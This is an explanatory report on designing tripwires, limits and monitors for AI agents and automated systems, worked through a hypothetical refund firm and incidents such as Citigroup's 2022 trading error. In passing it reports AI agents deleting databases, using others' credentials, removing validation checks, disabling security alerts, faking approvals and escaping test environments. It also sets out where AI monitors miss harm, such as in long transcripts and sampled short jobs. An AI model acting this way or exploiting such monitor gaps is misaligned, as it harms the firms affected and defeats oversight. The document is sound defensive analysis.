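For AI agents, limits on access matter as much as any delay. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds left no time for anyone to step in, but it could not have deleted backups it had no access to. The refund firm could issue each agent a key that works for one customer's case, allows refunds up to the amount that customer paid, and expires after ten minutes. If the firm then stopped issuing keys, every agent would lose access within ten minutes. At the faulty rate, the agents could issue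 at most 2,000 more refunds in that time, worth $80,000, and the bank could still recall all of them.

An agent with a narrow key stalls whenever a job needs more access than the key allows, and staff who are tired of the interruptions will be tempted to issue broader keys. Strict access controls can also obstruct the people who have to fix a fault. Cloudflare's security systems kept engineers from tools they needed during both of its 2025 outages, and the company has since built emergency access routes for 18 important services.

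### The case against slack

Slack slows a firm down and costs it money every day, but helps only on the rare day when something goes wrong. Delay can also be dangerous. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that a recent monthly Microsoft update repaired about 1,400 security flaws, roughly eight times as many as a year before, because AI tools now find them faster. While a fix goes through a staged release, the machines still waiting for it have a known flaw. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had sent out configuration updates instantly to stay ahead of attackers.

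A short stage would often be enough, though. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the software a certain routine message, so a trial of a few minutes on a few hundred machines would very probably have exposed the fault. Staging also doesn't have to reduce the number of changes. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers in one week, and each spread in waves that overlapped with the others.

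Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on the firm's other safeguards. Suppose the refund desk runs around the clock and one refund in 1,000 leads to an extra phone call that costs $5. The 60-minute hold then costs about $53,000 a year. Without an automatic trip, the hold saves $120,000 each time the sudden fault occurs. With a trip that works nine times in ten, it saves only $12,000 per fault on average, so the fault would have to occur more than four times a year to justify the hold. The slow fault costs $144,000 even when the trip works, so the hold is worth having if that fault occurs at least once every 2.7 years. A firm with a good tripwire should therefore judge a hold mainly by the slow faults it would catch.

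The harder problem is that people remove slack when nothing has gone wrong for a while. CrowdStrike trusted its rule files partly because earlier ones had caused no trouble. Amazon added slack in March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site, one of which reportedly lost it 120,000 orders. It introduced what an executive called "controlled friction" for critical changes, according to Fortune (2026). But The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the stricter reviews as a three-month measure while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

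AI agents add to the pressure, because they produce changes faster than people can read them. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes that went in without any review rose by 31.3 per cent.

Slack is more likely to survive if it is the default and removing it takes effort. Before Snapstone, Cloudflare's teams could release configuration in stages, but setting this up took each team a lot of work, and many did not do it. Snapstone now does it for them, and an AI reviewer flags code that breaks the company's engineering rules. The refund firm could require anyone who wants to shorten the hold to redo the time comparison first, since a 45-minute response fits into a 90-minute hold but not a 30-minute one.

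## Choosing what to monitor

Extra time helps only if the firm detects the fault before that time runs out. The refund firm could monitor hundreds of quantities. Some measure an outcome, such as the money leaving the firm, and the rest indicate a particular fault, such as a duplicated message or an agent citing an out-of-date policy.

A limit on an outcome works even when nobody knows the cause. Refunds could jump to 200 a minute because the agents misread a policy, because a software update submitted every claim ten times, or because fraudsters found wording that the agents always accept. One limit on refunds per minute catches all three. Detecting each cause separately would take three detectors, and they would all miss a fourth cause, which a complex system will eventually produce.

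A fault detector can act before the firm loses money and show staff what to repair, whereas an outcome limit trips only after some harm has occurred and leaves staff to find the cause. Knight Capital had a fault detector in its Power Peg e-mails and an outcome limit in its $2 million account limit, but neither could stop an order. A firm should rely on outcome limits to trip the system and use fault detectors to catch known faults sooner.

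### Balances, volumes and money

A balance check compares what enters a process with what leaves it. Knight did not compare the customer orders entering its router with the orders going out. At the refund firm, every refund should match a payment by the same customer, and a customer's refunds should never add up to more than that customer paid. Such a check catches duplicates, loops and misplaced decimal points. It misses refunds that balance but are still wrong, such as $40 returned to a customer who paid $40 but wasn't entitled to a refund.

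A balance check can detect a fault only as quickly as the slower of its two records allows. Suppose the firm compares refunds with returned goods, and parcels arrive on average five days after the refund. In normal operation, 144,000 refunds worth $5.76 million are waiting for their parcels. Forty minutes of the sudden fault adds $320,000, which widens the gap by less than 6 per cent and could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy weekend. The payment records are available at once, so the firm should use them for the tripwire and leave the parcels for a monthly audit.

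Limits on volume and money catch surges. The firm needs to limit both the number of refunds and their total value, since one mistaken refund of $50,000 hardly changes the count. It should also set a minimum, because a process that stalls silently produces no errors and no payments.

Counts over different periods catch different faults. In the slow fault described earlier, the rate rises by two refunds a minute every minute, and a trip at 200 a minute comes too late to save $144,000. Suppose the firm also allows no more than 2,400 refunds in any 60 minutes, twice the normal number. After t minutes of the fault (up to 60), the count for the past hour is

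1,200 + t²

so this limit trips after about 35 minutes. Only the excess refunds from the first five minutes are final by then, about 25 of them, worth $1,000. The hourly limit can be tighter than the one per minute because busy and quiet minutes partly cancel out.

### Errors, unusual behaviour and decoys

Errors and retries often rise before losses do, so monitoring them can give a firm time to respond. They are good signals for ordinary software, which usually produces an error when it fails, but poor ones for AI agents, which often report success after failing. A better signal for an agent is the number of its actions that the permission system refuses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its test agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. An agent that is refused the same action several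 times may be about to look for a way around the refusal.

Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a record of usual behaviour, such as which tools an agent uses, in what order and at what time of day. It can detect faults that nobody anticipated. But it also flags harmless changes, such as a new product line, and it can miss a fault that was already present when the firm made the record.

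A decoy is a file, password or account that has no use in the business, so any contact with it is suspicious. The refund firm could create customer accounts that belong to nobody. Decoys give few false alarms once the firm has excluded backup programs and search indexes, which open everything. They work well for catching intruders and agents that look outside their task, but poorly for catching random errors. If one account in 10,000 is a decoy, a fault that pays 200 random accounts a minute takes 50 minutes on average to hit one.

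All the signals a firm monitors should come from records that its agents cannot write to or switch off. OpenAI describes an agent that interpreted its user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering security alerts, and disabled them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change, so a tripwire that counted approvals would not have been triggered.

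### Must every trigger be foreseen?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that kill switches will work for AI agents. Someone has to anticipate the events that trigger one and specify them in advance, and they argue that this will often be impossible for an agent working by itself in unfamiliar situations.

Their opening example is a good test of the objection. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

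A rule against selling anything below cost would have covered the free PlayStation, the worst of the discounts and the metal cubes, which nobody would have written a specific check for. If the machine had stopped once its running loss reached $200, the *Journal* version would have lost less than a fifth as much. Neither rule would have prevented it from buying the fish at a fair price, but a list of permitted goods would have. No financial limit would have stopped Claude from telling people that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

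So the objection is about half right. A firm doesn't have to foresee the cause of a failure, but it does have to foresee the kind of loss and find a way to measure it. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment to a colleague would have stayed within any limit on volume or money. The firm should therefore start with the list of losses from an STPA analysis and find at least one measurable outcome for each. Where there is none, it has to restrict what the agent can do. The objection applies most to agents with broad, open-ended jobs, because their list of possible losses is very long, while the list for a refund desk is short.

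Monitoring designed around expected dangers can miss unexpected ones. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two occasions when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. An AI monitor flagged both, but a second stage, which selects cases for staff to read, left both out, probably because Anthropic had designed it to favour a set of high-risk scenarios. A simple limit on deletions per minute would very probably have caught both.

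### Harm that builds slowly

Some faults never cross a limit. Suppose the refund agents begin to accept one extra claim a minute that the firm's policy excludes. The refund rate rises from 20 to 21 a minute, which no sensible limit would catch, and every refund matches a real payment. The firm loses $57,600 a day, so in just over two days it loses more than the $120,000 it would lose in the sudden fault with no tripwire.

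Complaints won't reveal it either, because customers seldom complain about receiving money they weren't owed. Complaints are useful when the person harmed notices and has a reason to speak up, such as a customer whose refund never came. Even then they arrive late, often after the payment is final.

Having a person review a random sample does work. About one refund in 21 is now wrong, so a daily sample of 60 would contain about three wrong refunds on average and would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. At five minutes each, the reviews would take five hours a day. The sample has to be random because reviewers who look only at the claims that the agents marked as doubtful will miss the mistakes that the agents did not mark.

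To detect gradual mispricing, a firm needs to compare prices with a fixed reference. If an agent lowers its prices by 1 per cent a week and the firm compares each week only with the week before, the difference never exceeds 1 per cent, yet after a year prices are 41 per cent lower. Comparing prices with costs, or with prices on the day the agent took over, would expose the drift. The firm can also have people do a small share of the work and compare their results with the agent's every month.

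Biased decisions are even harder to detect, because each one may look defensible on its own. Gardhouse and colleagues recall a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it ranked candidates lower when their résumés mentioned women's activities. Such a pattern appears only when somebody compares outcomes between groups, which can take a long time. If a hiring agent passes 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, a firm needs about 1,250 applicants of each sex for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. With 100 women applying each month, that takes more than a year. The firm can get an answer in an afternoon by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in one detail, such as a mention of women's activities. A gap between groups may have an innocent explanation, so the firm should investigate it, putting the agent's decisions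 on hold in the meantime if the stakes are high.

Firms can also search old records for harm that they missed. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. That was too late for the discovery to serve as a tripwire, though it could still help prevent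 later incidents.

### AI models as monitors

Counts cannot show that an agent misled a customer or used a colleague's password, so developers use a second AI model to read what the agent did. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, defines "real-time failure detection" as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. Its *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says the need for such monitoring depends on the stakes, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and what tools and memory the agent has. Because no single check catches everything, it recommends checks before each action, during it, and across many steps. At the refund firm, these could be a match against the payment record, an AI reviewer reading the agent's work, and a limit on the hourly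 total. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, according to the paper.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system that uses little computing power on most traffic and more on suspicious cases. The first layer uses activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms, and also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they do not flag, to check for misses. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Two further layers reconstruct the case and compare it with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its internal activity, so it would have to start with the reviewer.

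OpenAI expanded the system after agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour produced an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easy test, because the system had just been improved in response to that incident. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its isolation. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later.

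Eighteen minutes is quick for a break-in that takes a day, but slow for refunds. If the refund firm's staff began work at minute 18 and needed their usual 15 minutes to decide, five to act and five for the recall, the response would take 43 minutes and the firm would still lose $104,000. The count of refunds per minute detects the same fault after one minute. Part of the delay comes from waiting for a review to run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI runs the review at the end of an agent's turn or when the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, and is moving towards a review at least every 30 minutes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds would have finished before such a review began.

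A high coverage figure can also be misleading if it leaves out some kinds of work. In March 2026 an OpenAI researcher's post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, reported that the company monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The Hugging Face incident began in July during security evaluations, where those monitors were not running.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has given detection rates. One of its monitors reads an agent's instructions and actions. In the April report, the version that reasons before answering flagged 94 to 97 per cent of attempts in a test where models pursued a hidden harmful task, and about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. The second stage discarded 95 per cent of the flags, leaving about one item in 2,000, and further filtering gave a researcher around 30 summaries a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts of staged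 misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four came through. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to over 99 per cent.

On one hard test, the monitor caught far fewer harmful transcripts when they were surrounded by long stretches of harmless work. It flagged 87 per cent when it read them alone, 63 per cent when 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless work came before them, and 32 per cent when another 200,000 came after them as well. Anthropic regards the last figure as less relevant because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a long transcript. On its own set of examples, extra length in front made no such difference. Even so, a firm should have its reviewer read an agent's work in short stretches.

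Sampling is most likely to miss short jobs. In April the monitor read a random quarter of the exchanges in which Anthropic's most common agent tools took an action. Each exchange includes the earlier ones, so a job with ten actions had a 94 per cent chance of being read at least once, but a job with one action had a 25 per cent chance unless another monitor flagged it first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal work by its advanced agents.

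An earlier Anthropic test gave much worse results. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. Repeating the check could help with the 12 in between, but probably not with the 20 that were always missed. Much of the gap between 50 per cent and 97 per cent probably comes from the choice of attacks, so a firm can't assume that a published rate applies to its own work. To measure its own rate, it has to plant known failures in its traffic and count how many the monitor finds.

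A reviewer model at the refund firm, like any second model, would tend to share some of the agents' mistakes. Visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as a signal, because newer models have more control over what appears in it.

False alarms limit what developers themselves will let these monitors do. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night, and alerts from internal coding agents page nobody. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. For now, an AI reviewer is best used for harm that can't be measured by counting, alongside outcome limits that don't depend on the reviewer.

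### Matching signals to harm

| Harmful pattern | Signal most likely to catch it in time | Signal likely to miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden surge of wrong refunds | Number and value of refunds per minute | Complaints, since the customers gain |
| Wrong refunds that increase gradually | Hourly and daily totals | A limit per minute |
| One enormous refund | Match with the amount the customer paid | Number of refunds |
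| The same claim paid several times | Match with the payment record | A reviewer who reads one claim at a time |
| A few wrong approvals among thousands | Random sample that a person reviews | Any limit on volume |
| Prices that drift downward | Comparison with costs or with fixed reference prices | Comparison with the previous week |
| Biased decisions | Results by group, and paired test cases | Review of single decisions |
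| Agent exploring systems it does not need | Decoys and refused actions | Limits on money |
| Mass deletion of records | Number of deletions, with a cap that blocks the rest | An AI review at the end of the agent's turn |
| Private details in an e-mail | Check before the e-mail goes out | Anything that acts afterwards |
| Process that stalls silently | Lower limit on completed work | Error counts |

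## Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more faults but also stops more legitimate work. A high threshold does the opposite. Moving it only trades spurious trips for missed ones, and to have fewer of both a firm needs a better signal. The right setting depends on how often each kind of error happens and what it costs:

yearly cost = (spurious trips per year × cost of each) + (faults per year × chance of missing one × loss from a missed fault)

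A firm should keep lowering the threshold as long as the losses it prevents are larger than the cost of the extra spurious trips.

The same costs determine how sure the firm has to be of a fault before it stops the process. If a needless stop costs S and a missed fault costs L, it should stop when the probability of a fault is greater than

S / (S + L)

A firm can set a much more sensitive threshold when stopping is cheaper. Suppose a needless 15-minute hold costs the refund firm $500 in staff time and phone calls, while missing the sudden fault costs $120,000. The firm should then hold payments whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.4 per cent, even though the rush will nearly always be genuine. If it could stop payments only by closing the refund desk for a day, at a cost of $40,000, the chance of a fault would have to be above 25 per cent to justify stopping.

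### A limit on refunds per minute

The refund firm averages 20 refunds a minute, but the number varies from one minute to the next. If customers make their claims independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 4.5. Factories have long used a rule of thumb from the control charts that Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, which is to investigate any reading more than three standard deviations from the average. For the refund firm, the upper limit would be

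20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

so the tripwire would act at 34 refunds. The chance of that in a normal minute is only about 0.0027, but a day has 1,440 minutes, so the firm would have about four false trips a day. At $500 each, they would cost it about $700,000 a year.

The rule works better in a factory because readings there are less frequent. For measurements that follow a bell curve, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the usual figure of one false alarm in about 370 observations. An inspector who measures one part an hour gets a false alarm about every 15 days, but a program that checks every minute gets one about every six hours. A designer should therefore decide how many false trips a year the firm can tolerate and set the limit accordingly.

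With a limit of 50, the calculation gives one false trip in about 150 years. The tripwire still catches the sudden fault in its first minute, and it catches the slow fault after 15 minutes, when the rate reaches 50 and the firm can still recall every wrong refund.

The 150-year figure is unreliable, though, because customers don't always claim independently. A faulty product or the end of a holiday sale brings in many claims at once. If genuine refunds doubled to 40 a minute, a limit of 50 would trip about every 14 minutes. A limit of 80 would almost never trip falsely even then, and would still catch 200 a minute immediately. The firm should therefore base its limit on the busiest genuine hour on record. If it also caps payments at 40 a minute, the tripwire has to count the refunds that agents request, because the number paid would never reach the limit.

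### Detecting a small increase

Suppose a fault raises the rate from 20 refunds a minute to 25. The five wrong refunds a minute cost the firm $288,000 a day, but a limit of 50 a minute would take about 100 days on average to trip.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects small increases by adding them up. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, describe the version for counts, which works as follows:

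1. Choose the normal rate, λ₀, and the higher rate that the test should detect, λ₁.
2. Calculate a reference value between them, k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀). For rates of 20 and 25, k is 22.4.
3. Start a running total, C, at zero. After each minute, add that minute's count, Y, and subtract k. If the result is negative, set it to zero: C = max(0, previous C + Y − k).
4. Trip when C exceeds a limit, h.

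In normal running the count averages 2.4 less than k, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 25 refunds a minute, the total rises by an average of 2.6 a minute. The table shows how it might grow in the first five minutes of the fault, even though none of the counts would look unusual on its own.

| Minute | Refunds | Running total, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 27 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.8 |
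| 4 | 26 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 28 | 14.0 |

The limit h sets the average time between false trips, and a designer can find that time by simulation. For the refund firm, a standard approximation gives about one false trip a year when h is 51. The next table compares this test with three fixed limits. All four catch the sudden fault in its first minute.

| Test | False trips at 20 a minute | Average time to catch a rise to 25 a minute |
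| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 34 | About four a day | 20 minutes |
| Limit of 40 | About one every two weeks | Five hours |
| Limit of 50 | One in about 150 years | 100 days |
| CUSUM with h = 51 | About one a year | 20 minutes |

The CUSUM trips as quickly as the limit of 34 does, but it trips falsely about once a year instead of 1,400 times. After 20 minutes the fault has produced about 100 wrong refunds, worth $4,000, and the bank can still recall them.

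The test depends heavily on knowing the normal rate. If the firm assumes 20 refunds a minute and the true rate is 21, the same CUSUM trips falsely about every five days. In simulations where the normal rate was estimated from past data, Heidema and colleagues found a 40 to 60 per cent chance that false alarms would come more often than intended. They developed a way to widen the limit to allow for this. When they applied it to past reports of travellers with chikungunya, a viral disease, it detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

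They are concerned with small counts and short records. The refund firm can estimate its average closely from one day's data, but its normal rate changes with the hour, the weekday and the season, so it would need a separate expected rate for each. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise from 20 to 21 would in theory take about six hours to do so. But day-to-day changes in real demand are larger than that rise, so the firm still needs people to check a random sample for small, steady faults.

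A rise to 25 can also have a harmless cause, so the first response to a CUSUM trip should be mild. The firm could hold new refunds in its own queue while someone checks 20 recent ones. If a fifth of recent refunds are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one wrong refund.

### When real faults are rare

An AI reviewer that reads each of the firm's 28,800 daily refunds raises a different problem. Suppose that one refund in 10,000 is wrongful, and that the reviewer flags 90 per cent of the wrongful refunds and 1 per cent of the good ones.

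| | Refunds per day | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful | About 3 | About 3 |
| Good | About 28,797 | 288 |

Only about one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the reviewer judges 99 per cent of refunds correctly. Good refunds far outnumber wrongful ones, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. For half the flags to be correct, the reviewer could flag no more than about one good refund in 11,000.

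If every flag stopped the process, the refund desk would stop about every five minutes. Having a person check each flag instead would cost more than it saved. A five-minute check at $30 an hour costs $2.50, and so few flags are correct that the firm would spend about $280 to find one wrongful refund of $40. Checking is worthwhile only for refunds above about $280, assuming wrongful claims are as common among large refunds as among small ones.

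A second, independent reviewer with the same accuracy would greatly improve the odds that a flag is correct. If the firm acted only when both reviewers flagged a refund, it would act on about two correct flags and three false ones a day. Since AI models share errors, the real gain would be smaller.

The number of flags is a much better trigger than any single flag. The reviewer normally raises one about every five minutes. If false flags were independent, a tripwire set at five flags in one minute would trip falsely about once in ten months. The sudden fault would produce about 180 flags a minute. Even if the reviewer recognised only one wrong refund in 20, it would still raise about ten a minute. The method fails only if the reviewer misses almost all the wrong refunds, which might happen if it misread the refund policy in the same way as the agents.

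A single flag from an unreliable detector justifies only a minor action on one item, such as holding a large refund for a person to check. To stop the whole process automatically, a firm needs a signal that is very rare in normal operation, such as a burst of flags or a count far above the busiest hour's.

### Leaving room for error and delay

The calculations so far work up from normal behaviour. A firm that knows where serious harm begins also has to work down from that point. Nuclear engineers do this when they set a reactor's trips. US regulations require each setting to be low enough that automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, 2021).

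Nuclear engineers start from the safety limit, which protects the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in. They set an analytical limit below it. Their safety analysis must show that the reactor will not pass the safety limit if protective action begins by the analytical limit. The trip setting is lower still, to allow for instrument error.

That last gap is necessary because a trip does not act at exactly the value it is set to. An earlier draft, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed number, from the trip point, the true value at which the trip acts. The trip point varies unpredictably because every measurement contains some error.

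Under one US reactor's operating rules, *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, the reactor trips when its instruments read 109 per cent of full power. The safety analysis assumes the true power is then 112 per cent, because calibration and measurement errors could make it that much higher than the reading.

Engineers allow for delay separately. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which covers a modern reactor design, counts the delay from when the reactor reaches trip conditions to when the control rods begin to fall. This includes the sensor's delay, the opening of the breakers and the release of the rods. For most accidents, the analysis then adds 2.47 seconds for the rods to fall about 85 per cent of the way. The operator must show in start-up tests that the real instrument delays are no longer than those assumed.

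The 2021 guide endorses an industry standard for estimating random instrument errors. Engineers must be 95 per cent confident that their allowance covers at least 95 per cent of the errors. If they don't have enough data for that, they must use a cautious upper bound and write down their reasons. The 2014 draft adds that it is safer to overestimate errors when choosing a setting, but to underestimate them when checking whether an instrument has drifted. A generous tolerance in that check would hide a faulty instrument.

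The refund firm could set a limit in the same way. Suppose it can bear at most 1,000 wrong refunds, worth $40,000, and does not want to rely on the bank to recall any. Its signal is how many more refunds than expected it issued in the past hour.

| Step | Refunds |
| --- | --- |
| Most the firm can bear | 1,000 |
| Less refunds that go out during a 90-second delay in counting and stopping, at 200 a minute | −300 |
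| Less refunds missing from the count because records arrive late | −50 |
| Highest safe threshold | 650 |

In a normal hour the count varies by only about 35, so the threshold is well above ordinary variation. If the fault produced 2,000 refunds a minute, 3,000 would go out during the delay, and no threshold could keep the total below 1,000. The firm would then have to cap the rate or hold the payments.

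During a holiday rush of 40 refunds a minute, the count would pass 650 after about half an hour unless staff had raised the expected rate beforehand. The reactor with the 109 per cent trip has a second trip setting for when it runs below full power, which may be no more than 10 percentage points above its current power. This setting falls automatically as power falls, but an operator has to raise it. The refund firm could likewise let software lower its limit on quiet nights but require a person to raise it, because a limit that rose automatically with demand would also rise during a slow fault.

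### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Trading firms distinguish between soft limits, which a user can override, and hard limits, which a user cannot. Citigroup's London trading business had both when one of its traders tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the business a total of £61.6 million. The following account comes from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

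The order screen had one box for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, then checked a third box that normally showed the basket's value. The data feed behind that box was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the box showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead with the order. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

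At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 for hard limits and the rest for soft ones, with only 18 lines visible at a time. The order triggered the business's soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and showed that the total "cannot be found" for lack of market data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, which the software allowed users to do without scrolling down. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

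| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard limits in the order screen blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was supposed to sell the shares gradually over the day. At 09:07 the trader saw in a risk report that the desk's position was $800 million short and growing, when it should have been more than $1 billion long. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by about 4 per cent. The controls and the cancellation kept more than 99 per cent of the mistaken basket out of the market, but the business still lost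 $48 million.

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the loss. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was $4 billion by the time of the error, but nobody had extended it to London. London's hard limit was $2 billion for each stock, some 12,000 times the average intended order of about $166,000. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion each, which was still below that limit.

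Three days later Citigroup cut the limit per stock to $250 million. This was sensible, but with 349 stocks, orders just below $250 million each would still add up to $87 billion. The following week Citigroup added a hard limit on the total of $4 billion, the level used in New York. That would have blocked the $444 billion basket, but not a mistaken basket of $3 billion, about 50 times what the trader intended. A second new hard limit, on the size of an order relative to normal trading in the stock, may catch some such mistakes.

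Another threshold had been too loose for two years. The trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. At 15 per cent, the system suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5 per cent threshold four days after the error. If a temporary increase had an expiry date, the old value would return unless someone made the case for keeping the new one.

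Changes to limits also need a record and an approver. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without getting approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but without a review nobody could tell whether those were justified.

The refund firm should set its soft limit just above the busiest normal level and its hard limit at the lowest level that no legitimate work should reach. If the software cannot calculate the total value of refunds, it should treat the limit on that total as exceeded, because missing data made Citigroup's warning useless when it was most needed.

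### How many alarms a person can handle

Anyone setting a threshold that alerts a person has to consider how many alerts that person already receives. The best-known benchmarks come from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that EEMUA recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

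Many plants far exceed those levels. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Human Factors 101 also cites Esso's investigators, who counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

The published benchmarks are a guide rather than a measured limit of human ability. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. It gives 12 alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term, but the time each alarm takes matters as much as the number. The refund firm's AI reviewer would raise about 12 flags an hour, and at five minutes each they would take up one person's entire shift.

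Citigroup's pop-up contained 711 warnings. The trader would have needed 24 minutes to read them at two seconds each, longer than the incident lasted. One line giving the total and the limit would have been much more useful.

One team monitoring trading received too many alerts and another too few. The trading system sent 284 alerts about very large orders to a desk that was covering for colleagues on leave, and the desk did not pass them on. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. In an earlier incident in May 2018, the monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in order and saw a rejected sale too late, which cost $2.7 million.

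Alerts should go out in groups, one for each underlying problem, with the largest first. Using different thresholds to start and end an alarm state also helps. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five. The gap prevents the state from switching on and off when the rate hovers around ten.

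A firm should also record how often people override each soft limit, because those who see a needless warning every day learn to click through it. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring overrides in the order system. After a smaller incident that November, a trader said the pop-up warning appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits.

Under the cost rule at the start of this section, a threshold can be worth having even if 99 trips in 100 are false alarms, provided a stop costs little and the fault would cost a lot. Such a threshold should trigger an automatic hold, because a person who is merely prompted to approve continuing will soon approve every time.

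## Building a trip that works when it is needed

A well-chosen threshold is useless if the tripwire is broken when a fault occurs. Staff soon notice when equipment they use daily breaks, but a tripwire may go years without a real fault to trigger it, and during that time a broken one looks the same as a working one. Safety engineers therefore design trips with unnoticed failures in mind.

### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

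A petrol tank at Buncefield, Britain's fifth-largest fuel depot, north of London, overflowed and exploded because a gauge stuck and the switch that should have stopped the filling could not work. *Buncefield* (2011), by the two regulators that investigated as the Competent Authority, describes the accident.

Tank 912, which could hold six million litres, began filling with petrol at 18:50 on a Saturday. One gauge supplied the level reading to the control room and to three alarms, each set higher than the last. At 03:05 the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels. Petrol kept flowing in, but no alarm sounded, and staff were used to waiting for one. The three alarms amounted to one safeguard because they all depended on the same gauge.

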